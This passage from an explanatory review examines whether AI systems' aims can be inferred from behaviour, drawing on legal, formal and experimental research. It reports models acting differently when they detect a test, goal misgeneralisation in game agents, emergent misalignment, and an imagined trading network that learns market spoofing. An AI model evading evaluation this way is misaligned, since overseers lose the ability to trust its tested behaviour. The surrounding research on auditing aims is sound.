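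Ward and colleagues tried such tests on GPT-4, an OpenAI language model released in 2023. Writing as a user who suspected a heart attack, they asked about chewing aspirin, and the model told them to call the emergency services. When they added that an ambulance was on its way, it recommended the aspirin. By the behavioural definition, it had intended to get the user to seek help. In another test, a single sentence of instructions was enough to give the model the intention of making the user say "banana". It hinted at a long yellow fruit, stopped once the user mentioned a banana, and carried on if the user mentioned an apple instead.

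A third test shows how the method can mislead. GPT-4 translated a French text that explained how to make the explosive C-4. When the user added that they already knew how to make C-4, the model refused. The definition, applied mechanically, implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives. Ward and colleagues suggest two other explanations. The model may not have recognised what the text described until it read the extra sentence, in which case it resembles Louis. Or it may have recognised the text from the start, and the extra sentence may have led it to put being harmless ahead of being helpful. The travel test has the same weakness. A message about prepaid commission also informs the assistant that commissions exist, and may suggest that somebody is checking.

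### Whether an aim is there to be measured

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, deny that aims can be measured objectively. They mainly criticise a related behavioural measure, which counts a system as directed at a goal to the extent that its choices can be predicted by assuming it pursues that goal as well as possible. Their running example is a mouse in a maze. If the maze contains no cheese, every path is equally good for finding cheese, so aimless wandering looks the same as a perfect search. They admit that technical repairs, such as first measuring what the agent is capable of, could probably deal with such cases.

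They think vagueness about goals is harder to repair. A mouse that runs to the cheese might be after this piece of cheese, any cheese, food in general or something yellow, and each of these goals has endless narrower versions. The problem gets worse when agents react to one another. If two mice compete for one piece of cheese, a mouse that walks away may be bluffing or may have a poor sense of smell. An observer has to model what each mouse expects the other to do, and the calculations soon become unmanageable.

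Rajcic and Søgaard argue that looking inside a system does not solve the problem of measuring its goals. Two systems may pursue the same goal through different internal states, and part of a goal may lie outside the system, as when a mouse searches for something yellow and the yellow thing it finds is cheese. To illustrate the first difficulty, they trained up to a thousand small neural networks, each on one of two simple classification tasks. They then trained another classifier to tell from a network's parameters which task it had learned, and it did no better than chance. They acknowledge that the classifier may have been the wrong kind for the job. The result is a reason not to assume that similar goals leave similar traces inside a system, but it is little evidence about how well more sophisticated methods would work on a large model's activity as it runs.

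Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that measuring a system's goals shows how well the system fits the observer's way of modelling it. Dennett could accept that, since he had tied the intentional stance to a predictor from the start. They also allow that such measures may be useful in suitable settings, provided that people state their assumptions. The traveller's assistant might be aiming at commission from one airline, commission in general or the firm's revenue this quarter, and all three would lead it to put a paying airline first. The differences will matter if the contracts change, but until then the traveller mainly needs to know whether payment affects the ranking.

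Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, come closest to a practical reply. They cite the objection and agree that behaviour is not enough, partly because an agent that fails may be incapable or misinformed rather than aimless. They had OpenAI's language model GPT-OSS-20B navigate small mazes to a target square. They also trained a separate network to reconstruct, from the model's internal activity, its internal map of the walls, the target and its own position. The reconstructed maps were rough, with about 70% of squares correct.

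The model's moves mostly fit these maps. On average, 82.5% were the best available according to the reconstructed map, compared with about 87% according to the real maze. Of its mistaken moves, 58% would have been right if the reconstructed map had been accurate, which suggests that the model was often heading for the target with a faulty picture of the maze. The maps help with the problem Louis poses because they give an observer some access to what the agent takes to be true. They help less with vagueness about goals, because the instructions told the model where to go. Arghal and colleagues also found that altering the internal activity at a single layer did not reliably change the moves, so they have not shown that the model used the information they decoded.

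### How the law infers and imputes intent

Courts infer what someone intended from conduct, documents and testimony, without needing a theory of mind. Bathaee (2018), in *The Artificial Intelligence Black Box and the Failure of Intent and Causation*, describes how this worked in the first criminal conviction for spoofing with high-speed trading software. Spoofing means placing orders to move a price while planning to cancel them. The trader, Coscia, had commissioned a conventional program with written rules. Its programmer testified that Coscia wanted it to act "like a decoy", and that it cancelled its large orders under specified conditions, such as after a certain number of milliseconds.

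Bathaee then imagines a neural network that learns to trade from data. Its designer sets profit as its only objective and gives it access to news, prices and a Twitter account. It learns to repost news articles around the time of its trades and to place many orders that it quickly withdraws. A share price collapses, the network profits, and investors sue for manipulation. The designer can truthfully say he never intended any of this, and nobody can find a rule in the network that shows otherwise. Bathaee concludes that where the law requires proof of an intended effect, there will almost never be liability.

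The loan applicant could face a similar obstacle. Bathaee notes that a claim of unconstitutional discrimination by a government body requires proof of discriminatory intent, which a black-box model may make impossible to obtain. If a public agency ran the credit model, the applicant might have no memo or line of code to cite as evidence. But Bathaee's conclusion seems too pessimistic about organisations that find out what their models do and keep using them. An email from a manager who welcomes the revenue from biased rankings is evidence of intent, however opaque the model is. Bathaee himself wants the legal tests to vary with how transparent an AI system is and how closely people supervise it.

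Another approach is to define intent so that it can apply to the algorithm itself. A regulator could then establish that a trading model was spoofing, and stop it, before anyone decided who was to blame. Ward and colleagues compare their definition with seven requirements that a legal scholar proposed for this purpose. An agent must foresee a result to intend it, but the result may be unlikely. Intent depends on the agent's own view of causes and effects, a failed attempt still involves intent, and anyone who intends an end intends the necessary means.

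Ward and colleagues' definition differs from the legal list on side effects. Under the legal list, someone who bombs a plane to collect the insurance on it indirectly intends the deaths on board, even if he doesn't want anyone to die. By that standard, an assistant whose model of the world included the traveller's near-certain loss would intend that loss, but not by Ward and colleagues' definition.

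Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, propose judging an algorithm's intent without reference to its mind. They argue that legal intent has always been a device for deciding when obligations arise, who deserves blame and which risks call for extra care. An American court once enforced the sale of a farm even though the seller said he had signed as a joke, because his words and conduct would have led a reasonable person to think he was serious. Courts also convict corporations, which have no minds, by imputing to them what their employees knew and intended.

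Gervais and Nay would let courts treat an AI system's conduct as intentional for particular legal purposes, on the strength of five factors:

- how far the system chose its own means
- whether it kept to an objective despite obstacles
- whether its makers designed it to win people's reliance
- how hard its behaviour is to explain
- how risky the setting is

Responsibility would stay with the people and companies behind the system. A court could attribute a biased ranking by the travel assistant to the firm, much as it attributes an employee's conduct to an employer.

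Opacity therefore has opposite effects in the two legal accounts. In Bathaee's, the claim fails because opacity prevents the claimant from proving what anyone intended. Gervais and Nay would let a court draw conclusions against a company that cannot explain a system it controls, or lower the standard of proof. Their approach suits the applicant better, because it was the lender who chose the model.

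Gervais and Nay wanted to show that current systems display the persistence that courts look for, so they gave an AI agent a programming task and sabotaged its working environment with missing components, refused permissions and corrupted files. In fifty trials, the agent often changed its methods, sometimes even its programming language, but it never switched to a different task, even when it gave up. This is good evidence that an agent can hold on to a goal someone gave it. Finding out whether it has any other goals is a different problem, and attributing the agent's conduct to a company does not solve it.

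### From purpose to behaviour in a tool and in a learned model

A hammer's shape shows what it is for. A rule-based booking program is harder to read, but if its makers wanted paying airlines to come first, they had to write an instruction to that effect, such as one adding ten points to those airlines' scores. In a learned assistant, the makers' wish to favour paying airlines can affect the ranking in several ways, and the ranking can favour those airlines even if nobody intended it.

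| Link between purpose and behaviour | Rule-based booking program | Learned travel assistant |
|---|---|---|
| What the makers specify | The ranking rule | A formula that scores the model's outputs during training |
| What else shapes the result | Bugs and faulty inputs | The training data, including patterns that nobody chose |
| What someone with full access finds | Code that states the rule | A very large set of fitted numbers |
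| What the operator can add | Settings that the programmers provided for | Instructions in ordinary language, usually hidden from the user |
| How many purposes it serves | Usually one | As many as the operators who build on the model |

Training can change a model's behavior beyond the subject of the training data. In *emergent misalignment*, further training on narrow material, such as harmful advice on one subject, makes a language model behave badly on many others. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) describes this work and an earlier finding that even harmless training data can weaken a model's safeguards. A travel firm that fine-tuned a model on its own sales conversations might therefore also change how the model behaves outside sales.

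The fitted numbers are hard to interpret even in models much simpler than a language model. Bathaee describes a classifier that separates two groups by drawing the line that leaves the widest gap between them. With two facts about each loan applicant, say income and debt, the lender could plot the line on paper and see why the classifier rejected someone. With hundreds of facts, the boundary has hundreds of dimensions, and nobody can picture it. A neural network also spreads information over many artificial neurons, so an investigator usually cannot trace a decision to a single one.

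The operator's instructions are the easiest link to read, for anyone allowed to see them. In the banana test, one sentence of instructions gave GPT-4 an intention that its developer had presumably never considered. A travel firm, a tutoring company and a bank can all build on the same model with different instructions, so knowing the developer's purpose reveals little about what a given product is for. Someone who inspects the model without its instructions could miss the intention they give it.

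### When training produces a different goal

Training can go wrong even when the developer specifies the right objective. In *goal misgeneralisation*, a system keeps its skills in new circumstances but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. The classic demonstration, published in 2022, used CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character dodges obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. According to Ward and colleagues, when experimenters moved the coin, the agent still dodged the obstacles skilfully but ran past the coin to the end of the level, even when the coin was placed directly in front of it. By the behavioural definition, getting the coin had therefore not been its reason for running right.

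CoinRun correctly rewarded agents for getting the coin, but "go right" earned the same reward as "get the coin" in every training level, so training could not favour one over the other. Agents trained on levels with the coin in varied places did learn to go for the coin. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes a related experiment in which agents trained where chests were twice as common as keys. When the experimenters reversed the proportions, the agents collected every key, although only half were of any use.

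The travel assistant could learn to pursue completed bookings in the same way if every satisfied customer in its training data had also completed a booking.

Arghal and colleagues report a milder and more recent example with a language model. In one version of their maze, the agent had to fetch a key to open a door, and it always succeeded. When they removed the door, making the key useless, the agent still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves took it closer to the key. In another maze, which had two equally short routes and a useless key on one of them, the agent collected the key 67% of the time and reached the target slightly less often than when there was no key (71% against 76%). The researchers conjecture that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games, and that this association competed with the goal in its instructions. They do not call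 this goal misgeneralisation, and the tendency to collect keys may reflect a distraction rather than an aim. But nobody had asked for this behaviour, and it showed up only because the experimenters built mazes in which keys were useless.

### Code that hides its purpose

The contrast between tools and learned models has limits, because people can write conventional code to deceive. In September 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of fitting diesel cars with software that detected official emissions tests from signs such as steering wheel position and speed. The software ran the pollution controls fully during a test and cut them back on the road, where the cars emitted up to forty times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. The cars passed laboratory tests for years, and suspicion grew after researchers measured cars' exhaust in ordinary driving.

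Volkswagen's software was therefore no easier to judge from its test results than a learned model would have been. But unlike a learned model, it contained conditions someone had written for recognising a test and instructions for what to do then, and an engineer with the code could find both and explain them to a court. Finding them was still hard, since engine software is long and manufacturers rarely publish it. Proving the purpose of written code can also be hard. Bathaee observes that if a trading program made legitimate trades 90% of the time and spoofed the other 10%, its designer could point to hundreds of thousands of innocent transactions.

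A learned travel assistant that prefers sponsors could resemble the Volkswagen software or be considerably harder to investigate, depending on where the preference came from. If the firm wrote it into the assistant's instructions, a court could order the firm to produce them, and anyone could read them. If it came from training, the firm could hand over the entire model and the preference could still be hidden. Investigators would have to compare the assistant's choices across many planted conflicts or try to interpret its internal activity, and the firm's own engineers might be unable to tell them what to look for.

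## Formal results on what behaviour reveals about aims

An investigator who compares an assistant's choices across many situations is trying to infer its aims from its behaviour. Machine-learning researchers study a mathematical version of this problem, called inverse reinforcement learning, and have proved results about how much an observer can infer. Most of these results hold even if the observer has unlimited data.

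### From behaviour back to reward

Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function, which assigns a number to each step an agent might take. A training program then searches for the policy that collects the most total reward. Later rewards usually count for less, so a reward *t* steps away adds γ^*t* times its value to the total, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from the policy and looks for the reward function, which is a mathematical stand-in for the agent's aim. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) had two uses in mind, teaching a machine from an expert's demonstrations and finding out what reward a natural system is optimising.

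The main difficulty Ng and Russell found is that many reward functions usually fit the same behaviour. The simplest example is a reward that never changes, which makes every policy optimal because none can do better than any other. Someone who watched the travel assistant for a year could explain all its bookings by supposing that it was indifferent to everything. Ng and Russell suggested choosing the reward function under which the observed policy beats its alternatives by the widest margin. This rules out indifference, but it gives no evidence that the chosen explanation is true.

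Less contrived reward functions can also be impossible to tell apart by behaviour. Suppose one assistant earns 1 point for each completed booking. A second assistant earns the same point, plus 0.5γ for bringing the traveller to the payment page, and loses 0.5 when she leaves that page, whether or not she pays. If she leaves one step later, the loss is discounted by γ, so the two extra amounts cancel exactly. The two assistants therefore behave identically in every environment. No observer could tell whether the second values the payment page for its own sake, but nobody needs to know, because the answer never affects what it does.

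Kim, Garg and colleagues (2021) object in *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the constant-reward example gives the false impression that rewards are never identifiable. Many researchers assume that an agent usually picks the better option and sometimes picks a worse one, but less often the worse it is. With a constant reward, such an agent would choose at random, so any steady preference rules that reward out. How often the agent picks each option also shows how strong its preference is. For example, if an assistant facing a one-off choice lists the cheaper flight first 80% of the time and the more expensive one 20%, the cheaper flight's reward is higher by λ ln 4, or about 1.39λ, where λ measures how erratically the assistant chooses.

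Choices with later consequences are harder to interpret. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) show why in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* by comparing the number of unknowns with the information available. With ten possible states and four actions in each, the reward function contains forty unknown numbers. The agent's policy gives only thirty independent numbers, because the four action probabilities in each state must add up to 1. The remaining ten reflect how much the agent values being in each state, and an observer can choose any values for them and still find a reward function that fits. An observer may therefore be unable to tell whether an assistant recommends a flexible ticket because it values flexible tickets now or because they lead to more bookings later.

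Cao and colleagues prove that an agent's policies in two environments can together determine its reward function up to an added constant. The reward function must be the same in both environments, and the agent's actions must have sufficiently different consequences in each. Policies under two different discount factors can also determine the reward. The result assumes that the observer knows the consequences of each action and how randomly the agent chooses.

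### When the agent may be irrational

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, study the case where the observer does not know how well the agent pursues its reward. They split an agent into a reward function *R* and a planner *p*, which turns a reward function into a policy. The planner contains all the agent's skill, biases and mistakes. Any pair (*p*, *R*) for which *p*(*R*) = π is an explanation of the policy π.

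Without assumptions about the planner, every reward function fits every policy, because one can always pair the reward function with a planner that produces that policy whatever the reward. Even a sensible explanation, consisting of a planner *p* and a reward function *R*, has an exact opposite that fits equally well. Let −*p* be the planner that treats each reward function as if its sign were reversed. Then −*p* given −*R* produces the same policy as *p* given *R*, since the two reversals cancel. If an assistant always books the cheapest suitable flight, it may want the traveller to save money and be good at achieving that, or it may want her to waste money and always choose the worst action for its own goal. Watching it in more environments cannot distinguish these explanations, because they predict the same action in all of them.

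Preferring the simpler explanation does not separate the helpful assistant from the perverse one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs an explanation, and reversing two signs adds very little to a program, so the two assistants are about equally simple. Some of the simplest explanations are also empty, such as one that gives the agent no reward and a planner that only lists what the agent does. They are simple because any explanation has to contain enough information to reproduce the policy, and the empty ones contain almost nothing else.

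A believable account of a person contains much more. In one experiment that Armstrong and Mindermann cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for goods. A full account would have to specify how strongly such irrelevant numbers sway each person, and why they seem to matter more for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore expect the true explanation to be more complex than the empty ones, but they argue for this informally and call it a conjecture. Their proofs also depend on the programming language in which the explanations are written. Someone could design a language in which the sensible explanation is one character long, so the proofs require a "reasonable" language in which operations such as reversing a sign are short.

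People nevertheless judge one another's motives all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people share assumptions about what others probably want and what counts as roughly rational behaviour, and that people did not learn these assumptions from observation alone. Dismissing the perverse travel assistant is reasonable, but it relies on such an assumption.

The result is most worrying for a machine that must infer what people want and act on it, since confusing *R* with −*R* would lead it to do the opposite. The traveller only has to predict her assistant, and both explanations predict the same next booking. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a post by one of the pair, illustrates the underlying point with two physical theories that make identical predictions, so anyone interested only in predictions can use either. Whether the assistant is helpful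 or perverse would matter to the traveller if a developer improved the model's planning without changing its reward, because a perverse assistant that stopped making mistakes would start wasting her money.

### A competent agent in new circumstances

Armstrong and Mindermann assume the observer knows the agent's complete policy. Real observers see an agent in some circumstances and have to predict what it will do in others. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) work out how much such observers can predict under some generous assumptions about the agent.

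Bellot and colleagues assume that the AI acts as if it had a causal model of the world and chose the decision with the highest expected utility according to that model. The observer sees the AI's decisions, their results and the utility it received. Bellot and colleagues also assume grounding, which means that the AI's model correctly predicts the effects of every available decision in the environment where it was observed. In symbols, P̂_*d*(*V*) = P_*d*(*V*) for every decision *d*, where *V* stands for all the variables, P for the real probabilities and P̂ for those in the AI's model. Grounding is a plausible assumption about an AI trained by reinforcement learning in the same environment.

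Circumstances then change, and the observer considers every internal model that fits the earlier data. The AI is *weakly predictable* if the observer can rule out at least one decision, because in every such model some other decision is better. It is *strongly predictable* if the observer can rule out all decisions except one. Weak predictability may be enough for safety if the decision ruled out is the dangerous one.

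Theorem 1 covers changes in which something fixes a variable *Z* at a value *z*. Utility runs from 0 to 1, and *c* is the information the AI has when it decides. For each decision, let *q* be the probability in the earlier data that *c* and *z* occur together, *m* the average utility in those cases, and *r* the probability that *Z* has a value other than *z*. The least that the decision can be worth in any model that fits the data is

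L = *mq* ÷ (*q* + *r*)

and the most that it can be worth is

H = (*mq* + *r*) ÷ (*q* + *r*).

For a decision *z*, the quantity *r* is the share of cases in which nobody saw what would have happened at *z*. L is calculated as if all those cases would have turned out as badly as possible, and H as if they would have turned out as well as possible. The AI is weakly predictable if and only if L for one decision is greater than H for another. An observer can therefore rule out a decision only when its best case is worse than another decision's worst case. If no pair of decisions meets this condition, two models always exist that fit everything the observer has seen but lead to different choices.

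Bellot and colleagues illustrate the theorem with a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, 0 and 1. Two-fifths of patients naturally have a certain blood pressure. Doctors now want to use the AI for people who take a second drug that holds everyone's blood pressure at that level. The table divides patients into five equally common types, but neither the AI nor the observer can see which type a patient is. Each cell gives the outcome of treatment 0, then of treatment 1.

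| Patient type | Has that blood pressure naturally | Outcome without the second drug | With the drug, in the first internal model | With the drug, in the second internal model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | bad, good | bad, good | bad, good |
| 2 | No | bad, good | bad, bad | good, bad |
| 3 | No | good, bad | bad, good | good, bad |
| 4 | Yes | good, good | good, good | good, good |
| 5 | No | bad, bad | bad, good | good, bad |
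| Share with good outcomes | | 0.4, 0.6 | 0.2, 0.8 | 0.8, 0.4 |

The two models predict the same outcomes without the drug, so no amount of data from ordinary patients can distinguish them. When the drug sets a patient's blood pressure, the first model predicts that treatment 0 will work for 20% of patients and treatment 1 for 80%, so an AI using it chooses treatment 1. The second model predicts 80% and 40%, so an AI using it chooses treatment 0. Most people who looked at the data would have bet on treatment 1, which did better overall. Among patients who naturally had the relevant blood pressure, it worked for all, while treatment 0 worked for half. But those patients may differ in fitness or in many other ways, so their results may not apply to someone whose blood pressure a drug has changed.

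The theorem gives the same answer without the table. No extra information *c* is involved, so both denominators equal 1. Treatment 0 is known to work for one-fifth of patients at that blood pressure and to fail for another fifth, and its effect on the other three-fifths is unknown. Its value therefore lies between 0.2 and 0.8, and the same reasoning puts treatment 1 between 0.4 and 1. The observer cannot rule out that treatment 1 is worse than treatment 0 by as much as 0.4, or that treatment 0 is worse than treatment 1 by as much as 0.8.

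In this example, everyone knows that the AI wants good outcomes for patients, and the uncertainty comes entirely from its beliefs. Even a doctor who had proved that the AI meant well would not know which treatment it would choose.

The observer can infer even less when the AI's goal is also uncertain. Bellot and colleagues suppose that training gave the AI an idea of health that might differ from the measured one. If the two ideas are unrelated, the observer can infer nothing from the AI's behaviour about its decisions in new circumstances. If the AI's idea agrees with the measured one in at least 90% of cases where the measured outcome is good, the worst cases are −0.64 for treatment 1 and −0.82 for treatment 0, compared with −0.4 and −0.8 when the goal is known. The observer also learns nothing if the AI is told that some part of the world has changed but nobody knows how.

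Another of their theorems applies to the loan applicant. Under one definition of fairness, a model is fair if it would expect the same result had the applicant belonged to a different group. Suppose that a model's utility is 1 when a borrower repays and 0 otherwise, and that 70% of approved borrowers from one group repay. The model might believe that anywhere from none to all of these approved borrowers would have repaid had they belonged to the other group, so the expected change in utility could be anything from −0.7 to 0.3. Such a range always includes zero, so behaviour alone can never prove that the model is unfair in this sense, and the range is too wide to prove that the model is close to fair. The theorem concerns the model's beliefs, so a regulator can still compare how often the model refuses people from each group.

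### When behaviour may depend on being tested

In the medical example, the AI behaves the same way whoever is watching. Santos-Grueiro (2026) drops that assumption in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* and considers models whose behaviour can depend on signs that they are being evaluated. Two hypotheses about such a model are *normatively indistinguishable* if they predict exactly the same results for everything the evaluator can observe but differ about what the model is ultimately like.

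The main theorem has three assumptions. First, the evaluator sees behaviour in only a finite set of interactions. Second, the possible explanations include models that respond to signs of evaluation. Third, at least two of the explanations predict the same behaviour in every tested interaction but different behaviour in some untested ones. The evaluator therefore cannot distinguish these explanations using only the tested interactions, however often they repeat the tests.

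The proof is short because the conclusion follows almost directly from the third assumption. If two explanations agree on everything a test covers, the test cannot separate them, whether or not the model can recognise a test. The model's possible ability to recognise tests matters because it makes the third assumption more believable. If the model could not recognise them, an evaluator could hope that tested behaviour was a fair sample of the rest. Santos-Grueiro accepts that tests can find faults and show how a model behaves within the range they cover, and does not present the theorem as a universal impossibility. Volkswagen's engine software met the assumptions for laboratory tests, but road measurements added new situations to the evidence.

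In a toy simulation, Santos-Grueiro ran a reliable agent and one whose behaviour depended on the setting through 100,000 episodes each. In tests, the reliable agent failed in 0.009% of episodes and the other in 0.008%. Outside the tests, the reliable agent failed 0.024% of the time and the other 48%. The theorem applies equally to a model that has overfitted to the format of its tests and to one that behaves differently to pursue some other objective. These two models differ greatly in intent but can produce the same test results.

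Santos-Grueiro also proves a more encouraging result. Let I be the amount of information that the model's surroundings carry about whether it is being tested, and V the largest possible difference between the probabilities of any behaviour in tests and in use. Then

V ≤ √(2I).

If the surroundings carry no information about whether a system is being tested, its behaviour cannot differ between tests and ordinary use. If that information, I, is 0.02, the probability of any behaviour can differ by at most 20 percentage points. Above 0.5, the formula allows any difference. Evaluators therefore have good reason to make tests resemble ordinary use, but even a small average difference could be serious if it fell on the few decisions with the highest stakes.

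### What an observer can still conclude

The bounds in Bellot and colleagues' theorem are sometimes narrow enough to be useful. Suppose that 90 of every 100 patients, rather than 40, naturally have the blood pressure that the second drug produces. Of those 90, treatment 1 works for 80 and treatment 0 for 10 (these numbers are also invented). Even if treatment 1 failed for all ten remaining patients and treatment 0 worked for them all, treatment 1 would still work for 80 patients and treatment 0 for only 20. An observer can therefore be sure that a competent AI with that goal will not choose treatment 0, without knowing the AI's internal model. The AI need not be perfectly competent either. When Bellot and colleagues let its beliefs in the original example be off by up to 0.1, the worst cases moved from −0.4 and −0.8 to −0.55 and −0.88.

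Bellot and colleagues also prove that their bounds tighten when the AI is competent in several environments and the observer has data from all of them. *General agents contain world models* (2025) proves that any agent able to achieve a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have learned an accurate predictive model of its environment, which an observer can extract from its policy. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the proof to agents that act partly at random and see only part of their environment. In these proofs, the observer only needs to question the agent, not look inside it.

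These proofs recover an agent's beliefs by assuming that its goals are known, whereas inverse reinforcement learning assumes that the observer knows how the world works and recovers the goals. An observer who is unsure of both cannot simply combine the two methods. If an AI system follows instructions, an evaluator can avoid part of the problem by setting the goal and seeing what the system does. This reveals what the system believes about the world, but not whether it has a further aim it would pursue unasked. Observing behaviour across varied environments can also mislead if the aim changes with the environment. For example, an observer who pooled one model's behaviour in two operators' products might look for a single reward function when there were two.

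Direct testing avoids much of the inference. A hospital that can run the medical AI on simulated patients who take the second drug will see which treatment it picks, without needing to know which internal model is responsible. Bellot and colleagues' limits matter most when nobody can stage the new situation in advance. If someone can, the remaining worry, raised by Santos-Grueiro, is that the AI may behave differently with real patients. None of the theorems gives the odds of identifying an aim from an ordinary set of observations. Researchers have had to measure those odds by experiment, including with Bayesian reward inference on language models.

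Finally, an observer may not need to identify a single aim. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) examine which uses of reward learning can tolerate the ambiguity that the data leave. A use can tolerate it if every reward function that fits the data leads to the same result for that use. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) gives an early example. Its algorithm learns to perform nearly as well as an expert, as measured by the expert's own reward function, even though it may never recover that function.

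The traveller can be equally relaxed if her circumstances are stable enough. Cao and colleagues point out that a reward function that can be used to imitate an agent in its present environment may fail to predict the agent's behaviour in another. If she flies the same route every month, an assistant that aims to save her money and one that aims to keep her as a customer may make identical bookings for years. She would need to know which one she had only if the firm's competitors closed and the firm no longer had to work to keep her.

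## Experiments that recover known aims from behaviour

To measure how well behaviour reveals an aim, researchers give an agent an aim, record what it does, and count how often a method correctly identifies the aim from the record.

### Thirty-six characters in a dungeon

Starace and Soule (2025), in *Behavioral Inference at Scale*, had a small language model, Llama 3.1-8B, play characters in a text-based dungeon game. Each character had one of 36 profiles, which paired one of four motivations (wealth, safety, exploration or speed) with one of nine value systems from Dungeons & Dragons. The value systems combine good, neutral or evil with lawful, neutral or chaotic. The character had to find the exit from a grid of a hundred rooms. Treasure on the way tested its motivation, and moral dilemmas tested its values. For instance, a character who wants wealth should take a heavy golden idol, while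 one who wants speed should leave it.

Starace and Soule then trained neural networks to identify an agent's motivation and value system from the record of a game, including the agent's actions and its questions about its surroundings. They used 10,338 games and kept 1,559 of them for the final test. The networks identified the motivation correctly 98 to 100% of the time, but the best network was right about the value system only 34.0% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing.

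Moral tests were common in the game, with dilemmas in 81% of the rooms and treasure in only 15%. When Starace and Soule raised the share of dilemmas from 30% to 81%, an older type of network's score on values rose only from 19.2% to 23.0%. Giving the network the agents' questions as well did not improve the score.

The main difficulty is that characters can do the same good deed for different reasons. A lawful good character helps a stranger out of duty, a neutral good one out of compassion, a lawful neutral one because the rules require it, and a true neutral one to keep things in balance. Theft and betrayal have fewer explanations, and the network identified evil characters more often than good ones (43.0% against 30.5% on average). It did best on chaotic evil, at 59.4%, but identified only 28.0% of neutral evil characters. When behaviour was ambiguous, it tended to answer "true neutral",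 and only 23% of those answers were right.

Motivations and values were not compared on quite equal terms. The prompt spelled out each motivation as an instruction (for wealth, "If it has value, you must have it") but left the model to recall the value systems from the game's handbook. Starace and Soule also expected neighbouring value systems to call for the same action in some dilemmas, so part of the confusion came from the game's design.

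A character's profile was also only a role in a prompt, and the model may not have played it faithfully. Starace and Soule kept only games that scored at least 0.7 out of 1 for consistency with the profile. But one chaotic evil character, offered power over helpless prisoners, reported the abuse to the authorities, and this action scored 0.9. Llama's safety training may have kept it from playing the role. No observer can recover values that the model did not act on, so 34.0% may understate how much behaviour reveals about values that an agent does act on.

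The results also depended on which model played the game. Starace and Soule ran the same networks, without retraining, on games played by three other models.

| Model playing the characters | Motivation named correctly | Value system named correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-8B | 100% | 34.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 60% | 21.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 59% | 16.4% |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 64% | 11.4% |
| Guessing | 25% | 11.1% |

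The network labelled 99% of Llama 3.3-70B's games "lawful good". That model played its roles about as well as the others, but its questions averaged 40 words, against 14 for the original model, so its games looked unlike anything in the training data. The desire for wealth remained easy to spot in every model, but the networks recognised only 6% of the safety-seeking characters that Mistral-7B and Llama 3.3-70B played. Networks retrained for each model might do much better, but nobody has measured that. A company that monitors its assistant this way would have to recheck the monitor whenever it changed the underlying model.

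### A distribution over possible aims

Starace and Soule's networks chose from a predefined list of aims. In *The Alignment Auditor*, Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025) instead try to reconstruct the reward function that a language model learned in training. Because many reward functions can fit the same behaviour, they give each candidate a probability and update the probabilities as evidence comes in.

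Their main experiment compares an ordinary language model with a copy that further training has made less toxic. That training used a toxicity classifier as its reward, so the experimenters know the true objective. Both models continue the same prompts, each writing about twenty tokens (words or parts of words). The method then takes these steps:

1. It converts each continuation *o* into a list of numbers, φ(*o*), taken from a language model's internal representation of the text. The reward is a weighted sum of those numbers, *R*(*o*) = θ·φ(*o*), and the weights θ are what the auditor wants to find.
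2. It starts with a bell curve centred on zero for every weight, so it does not assume that any feature of a text is good or bad.
3. It treats each pair of continuations as a choice in which the trained model's text, *o*⁺, beat the original model's text, *o*⁻. The probability of that choice is 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−α[*R*(*o*⁺) − *R*(*o*⁻)])), where α sets how reliably the higher reward wins.
4. It applies Bayes' rule, which shifts probability towards weights that make the observed pairs likely.

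A simplified example with invented numbers shows how the evidence narrows the possibilities. A text has only one feature, rudeness, whose weight is +1, 0 or −1. In every pair, the trained model's text scores two points lower for rudeness. With α at 1, the probability of such a pair is 0.12 if training rewarded rudeness, 0.5 if training ignored it and 0.88 if training penalised it.

| Pairs observed | Training rewarded rudeness | Ignored it | Penalised it |
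|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 1 | 8% | 33% | 59% |
| 2 | 1% | 24% | 75% |
| 5 | Under 0.1% | 6% | 94% |

A real model has too many weights for an exact calculation, so Bou and colleagues approximate the answer with a separate bell curve for each weight. They process the data in five rounds, each starting from the result of the one before. Less ambiguity remains if the curves get narrower, but if they widen, the new evidence may conflict with the old, or a weighted sum may be the wrong kind of reward.

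Narrow curves show that the method's uncertainty is low, but its result may still be wrong. On a model with one billion parameters, five rounds produced much narrower curves than one round, yet the inferred reward picked out the trained model's text about equally often (75.2% against 76.0%). Bou and colleagues therefore check the result in other ways.

To check whether the method becomes less certain when it should, the experimenters inserted irrelevant keywords into some prompts. When an affected text was compared with an ordinary one, the method was more uncertain about the affected text 86 to 88% of the time. A toxicity classifier's scores separated the two kinds of text barely better than chance.

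A stricter check is to train the original model again with the inferred reward in place of the true one. With the reward from the first round, the model learned to avoid toxicity by writing fragments such as "Edit. And". With the rewards from later rounds, it wrote coherent text, and its toxicity fell about as much as it had under the true reward.

Bou and colleagues repeated the inference on models trained to be helpful, with a separate helpfulness model supplying the true reward.

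| Training objective | Size of model (parameters) | Trained model's text preferred | Good text scored above bad text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less toxicity | 1 billion | 75.2% | 83% |
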